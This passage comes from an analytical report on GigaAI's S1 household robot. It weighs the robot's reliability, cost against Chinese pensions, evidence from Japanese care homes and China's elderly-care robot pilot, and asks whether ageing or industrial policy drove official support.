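The S1 suits this couple better than it suits most people who need care, because almost everything they asked for is a household task. People's Daily Online reports that the robot can do seven kinds of subtask by itself, including heating food, washing dishes, wiping tables and folding clothes. If it did these reliably, the couple might be able to stay in their home longer.

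Reliability matters more to older people than to a younger family. GigaAI's similar Maker H01 robot heated food successfully in 85% of attempts after training. If the S1 had the same success rate and heated two meals a day, it would fail about nine times a month. A 75-year-old could slip on spilled soup that a 40-year-old parent would just mop up. Gu Jie, the chief executive of Fourier Intelligence, a Shanghai company that began with rehabilitation robots, said that older people need robots that do simple things reliably, predictably and safely, such as handing over a glass of water (Zhou and Guo, *Humanoid Robots Swap Dance Moves for Household Chores*, July 2026).

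The couple could get some of this help in simpler ways. A phone can remind them to take their medicine. Zhou and colleagues describe a family robot from a Beijing company that recognises an older person, alerts relatives to a missed dose and calls for help after a fall. They also met a man in his 90s who plays chess and talks with a robot that cost about 2,000 yuan. China has 80,000 community dining points for older people, which feed more than 3 million people a day. The strongest case for the S1 is work that none of these can do, such as changing the sheets, cleaning the toilet and fetching things from a low cupboard.

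One of them might have a stroke and need help to get out of bed. A person who weighs 60 kilograms presses down with almost 600 newtons, and the load shifts as the person bends, slips or grabs at the robot. A carer has to feel these movements and respond before the person falls. Zhu's main safety feature, an arm that gives way when someone pushes against it, is safer in a kitchen but would give poor support to someone who leaned on it. If the robot also froze whenever it touched an older person, it could not help with personal care. GigaAI would need a separate way of controlling the arms, stronger hardware and new safety tests.

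Robots that work closely with people need to be safer and more precise than robots for general housework, according to care-robot developers in Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Sympathetic' humanoids at vanguard of robot solutions to elderly care* (2025). One developer said that a care robot's daily work included helping people out of bed and supporting them on the way to the bathroom.

Housework robots could still help frail people indirectly by saving their carers' time. If a daughter spends three hours a day on housework for her father and three on his personal care, a robot that took over half the housework would save her an hour and a half, a quarter of the time she spends looking after him. The working mother who wrote to GigaAI also cares for her parents, and she hoped a robot would give her more time with her children. Both of Huang's reasons apply to families like hers. But she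 would save little time if she had to watch the robot or clean up after it.

### Who could pay for it

GigaAI hopes to bring the S1's hardware cost down to about 100,000 yuan by June 2027. Whether older people could pay that much depends mostly on which pension they have. At the end of 2025, 152 million people drew pensions from the scheme for urban employees and 188 million from the scheme for other residents, many of whom are farmers. Based on official spending figures for 2023, the average monthly pension was about 3,700 yuan in the urban employees' scheme and 220 yuan in the other residents' scheme.

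| Household | Monthly pension income, in yuan | Time needed to cover 100,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Couple with two average employee pensions | 7,400 | Just over 1 year |
| One person with an average employee pension | 3,700 | A little over 2 years |
| Couple with two average resident pensions | 440 | 19 years |
| One person with an average resident pension | 220 | 38 years |

These times assume that the household spends nothing on food, rent or medicine. Paying for the robot over five years would take almost a quarter of the first couple's income, not counting repairs. Some couples would pay that to avoid moving into a care home. People who depend on a resident pension cannot afford the robot unless their children or the government pay for it.

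Long-term care insurance is unlikely to cover the difference. At the 2025 rate, five years of benefits for one person come to about 48,000 yuan, which is less than half the price of a robot and would leave nothing for human help. Robots for all 1.93 million recipients would cost 193 billion yuan, more than five times the insurance's income that year. Robot housework may also not qualify, because the insurance covers basic care and related medical services.

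Some specialised machines are much cheaper. According to China Daily, robots that help with bathing cost 30,000 to 50,000 yuan on average, and exoskeletons that help people walk typically cost more than 10,000. The newspaper says most households cannot afford even these prices. Still, 100,000 yuan would buy two or three bathing robots, and the S1 cannot help with bathing.

Li Zhucui, a sociologist at the Heilongjiang Provincial Academy of Social Sciences, told Zhou and colleagues that smart devices could bring health monitoring and other services to remote villages and narrow the gap with the cities. This is convincing for a cheap, low-maintenance device such as a blood pressure monitor that sends readings to a doctor, but less so for a heavy wheeled robot that needs level floors and a technician nearby. Li also warned that people with dementia or severe disabilities may find the devices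 hard to use.

Adult children may be more realistic customers than their parents, since many have higher incomes and would pay for help they cannot give in person. The S1 could therefore reach older people through the two-earner households in Huang's argument, but families without a well-paid son or daughter would still not have one.

### What happened in Japanese care homes

Japan has used robots in elderly care for longer than China, with mixed results. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied more than 800 Japanese nursing homes. To estimate the robots' effect on staffing, they used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could have misled them, because well-managed homes may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff. Their method relies on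 the subsidies affecting staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots.

Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter burden of care. In a later study that followed homes over time, they also linked robots to better care, including fewer pressure ulcers and less use of restraints.

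This supports using robots to make care jobs easier to fill, but not to run a care home with fewer staff, since employment went up. The robots were also very different from the S1. They included bed sensors and lifting aids, which each do one job in a building where trained staff are always present.

James Wright, an anthropologist, reached a less favourable conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent months in a nursing home in Kanagawa prefecture that was trying out the lifting robot Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the small humanoid Pepper. Staff had to move, clean and start the machines, explain them to residents and watch them during use. Care workers soon stopped using Hug because it was cumbersome and took time away from residents. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a staff member had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. One resident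 became very attached to Paro, and another tried to strip off its fur.

Wright observed one home closely, while the economists compared hundreds from a distance, so both accounts can be right. The type of robot probably explains much of the difference. A bed sensor saves workers from checking on sleeping residents and needs almost no attention, but a machine that handles people or moves around needs someone to look after it. The S1 is closer to the second kind, at least until it makes far fewer mistakes.

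There is even less evidence from private homes. After two decades of public support for care robots in Japan, only about 2% of 444 people who provided home care there had any experience with one, according to a survey cited by Wright.

### China's pilot and the Lumen S1

In 2025 China began a pilot for elderly-care robots. MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs run it together and announced a list of projects in September, according to Zhou and colleagues. Each project pairs a robot developer with an organisation that will use the robots. The ministries asked for at least six months of testing, in at least 200 households for home robots and at least 20 communities or institutions for other robots. The pilot runs until 2027.

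This pilot requires 200 households for a home robot, twice as many as GigaAI promised for the S1. If none of the 200 had a serious accident in six months, the upper limit on the true accident rate over that period would be about 1.5%, half the limit for 100 homes. The minimum period matters too because a family may enjoy a robot for two weeks and then stop using it.

The Ministry of Civil Affairs lists the pilot among its work for 2025 but gives no results, such as how many robots passed or whether older people kept using them. Coverage of the S1 does not link the robot to the pilot. If GigaAI has joined the pilot without announcing it, older people's needs play a larger part in the project than its publicity suggests.

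The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for elderly-care robots in 2025, and China led the drafting. The standard sets technical benchmarks for design, manufacturing, testing and certification, according to China Daily. GigaAI could use it to support a claim that the S1 is suitable for older people, but a company that sells only a housework robot has less reason to use it.

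Optics Valley Dongzhi, a Wuhan company that the innovation center's founding partners helped set up, makes a robot that fits the ageing argument better. Zhou and Guo say its Lumen S1, which is unrelated to the SeeLight S1, can monitor residents' safety, provide emotional support, manage health information and help with daily living in nursing homes. Help with daily living could mean lifting someone out of bed or only bringing them a drink, and they give no success rates for either.

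Even so, a care home is an easier place to start. Staff can step in when the robot fails, the corridors are wide, and residents can share the cost. If a home with 50 residents bought a robot for 100,000 yuan, the cost would be 2,000 yuan per resident. Huang also forecasts that robots will reach care institutions before ordinary homes.

Residents also have to accept the robot. Qu Suling, a 66-year-old from Shenyang, told China Daily that robots were "too cold and emotionless" and that a faulty one could hurt her. The couple who wrote to GigaAI were keen to have one, but requests from people who apply for a trial are weak evidence of what older people in general want, so the company should be careful about what it concludes from its 2,000 messages.

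### Whether ageing drove the support

The ageing argument could be partly right even if it had little to do with why Hubei supported the robot or why GigaAI built it. People often find good reasons for a decision after they have made it. Officials would probably mention ageing whether it was their main motive or a useful justification, so Huang's remark is weak evidence either way. Better evidence would be where the money went, which tasks the robot learned and which results the authorities asked for, because these are harder to explain as publicity.

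| Possible motive | What one would expect to see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Care authorities involved from the start, frail people among the users, training in personal care, and measures of carers' time | Older people are one of the trial groups, and officials and reporters mention ageing |
| Industrial growth | Investment funds, targets for local suppliers, factories and support for many kinds of robot | All of these |
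| Data | Free robots in varied homes and permission to use the recordings | GigaAI planned both |
| Consumer spending | A price target, retail partners and subsidies for buyers | GigaAI has a price target and a furniture chain as a partner, but no known subsidy |

Industrial growth best explains the province's and the city's support. Hubei created an investment fund for humanoid robots, and household robots were not a priority in Wuhan's plan. People's Daily Online's report on the S1 demonstration cited the humanoid alliance on the 10 billion yuan fund and the aim of making 85% of core components locally, but mentioned no target for older people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) describes the innovation center as effectively a "school" for newly built robots, and most of the center's mock settings are workplaces.

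China's oldest regions don't seem to be ahead on robots, which also suggests that ageing does not decide where the money goes. Shenzhen has one of the most ambitious robot plans in the country, yet only 5.4% of its residents were 60 or over in the 2020 census. The three north-eastern provinces of Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang were among the four oldest, but none of them is among the ten regions that the industry ministry ordered to put robots to work in 2026. Guangdong, one of the youngest provinces, is on that list. The order concerns workplaces, so it favours places with many factories, but this supports the view that industry comes first.

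Shanghai's support for a companion robot started from older people's needs, whereas Hubei started with a robot industry and named older people among the customers. In December 2025 Shanghai added a robot called "youni" to its catalogue of rehabilitation devices that older residents can rent. It can talk, send emergency alerts and arrange for someone to accompany its user to a medical appointment, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Rent a robot companion for your retirement?* (2025). Shanghai also has large industrial ambitions for robots, so one government can both respond to older people's needs and promote a robot industry.

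GigaAI's decisions fit the data motive well. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told AFP, "We don't have a robot internet yet." He thought putting a robot out in the world and studying what happens was more informative than keeping it in a laboratory. Ji Junjie, an algorithm specialist at Beijing's humanoid robot center, told China Daily that developers had limited opportunities to enter older people's homes or care facilities. This makes homes with older people particularly valuable to robot companies, and a free trial that welcomes older people would give GigaAI access that its competitors lack. The trial could also make the robot better for older people, but only if GigaAI used the recordings for that purpose.

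The other obvious commercial motive is consumer sales, since the S1's price target and planned appearance in furniture malls only make sense if GigaAI hopes to sell to ordinary families. Other companies have larger ambitions for the home. Tian Hua, whose company owns the maker of the small Q1 robot, told China Daily that people might come to use AI and digital services through a personal robot, much as they now do through a phone. A company that made such a robot could sell services through it for years, to customers of any age.

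The strongest objection to this reading is that ageing may help explain the other motives. Investors expect a large market for home robots partly because there will be more older people, and factories want robots partly because there will be fewer young workers. National policy treats care for older people as both a duty and a source of growth. In its 2026 work report, the government promised more elderly care services and, in the same passage, vigorous support for the "silver economy", meaning goods and services for older people (Wang, 2026, *Draft govt work report*). An official who supports a robot company for the sake of growth may also believe that it will help older people.

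But such an indirect influence explains support for almost any labour-saving machine, so it doesn't explain why Hubei would choose a wheeled housework robot over bathing machines or more carers. The sums involved also suggest different priorities. All levels of government in China spent about 120 billion yuan on elderly care services and welfare in 2025, while embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Most of the money raised was investment that people hope to get back, so it wasn't taken from care, but it shows that robots attract capital much more readily than care workers do.

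On present evidence, industrial growth was probably the authorities' main motive, and data and future sales were probably GigaAI's. Ageing helped them explain the project and may have strengthened their belief that people would buy the robot. The home trial could change this assessment. GigaAI could reserve a share of the 100 places for people already assessed for long-term care insurance, and ask Wuhan's civil affairs bureau to help choose them. It could then publish how many hours of work the robot saved their carers, how often someone had to intervene, and how many households still wanted it after six months.
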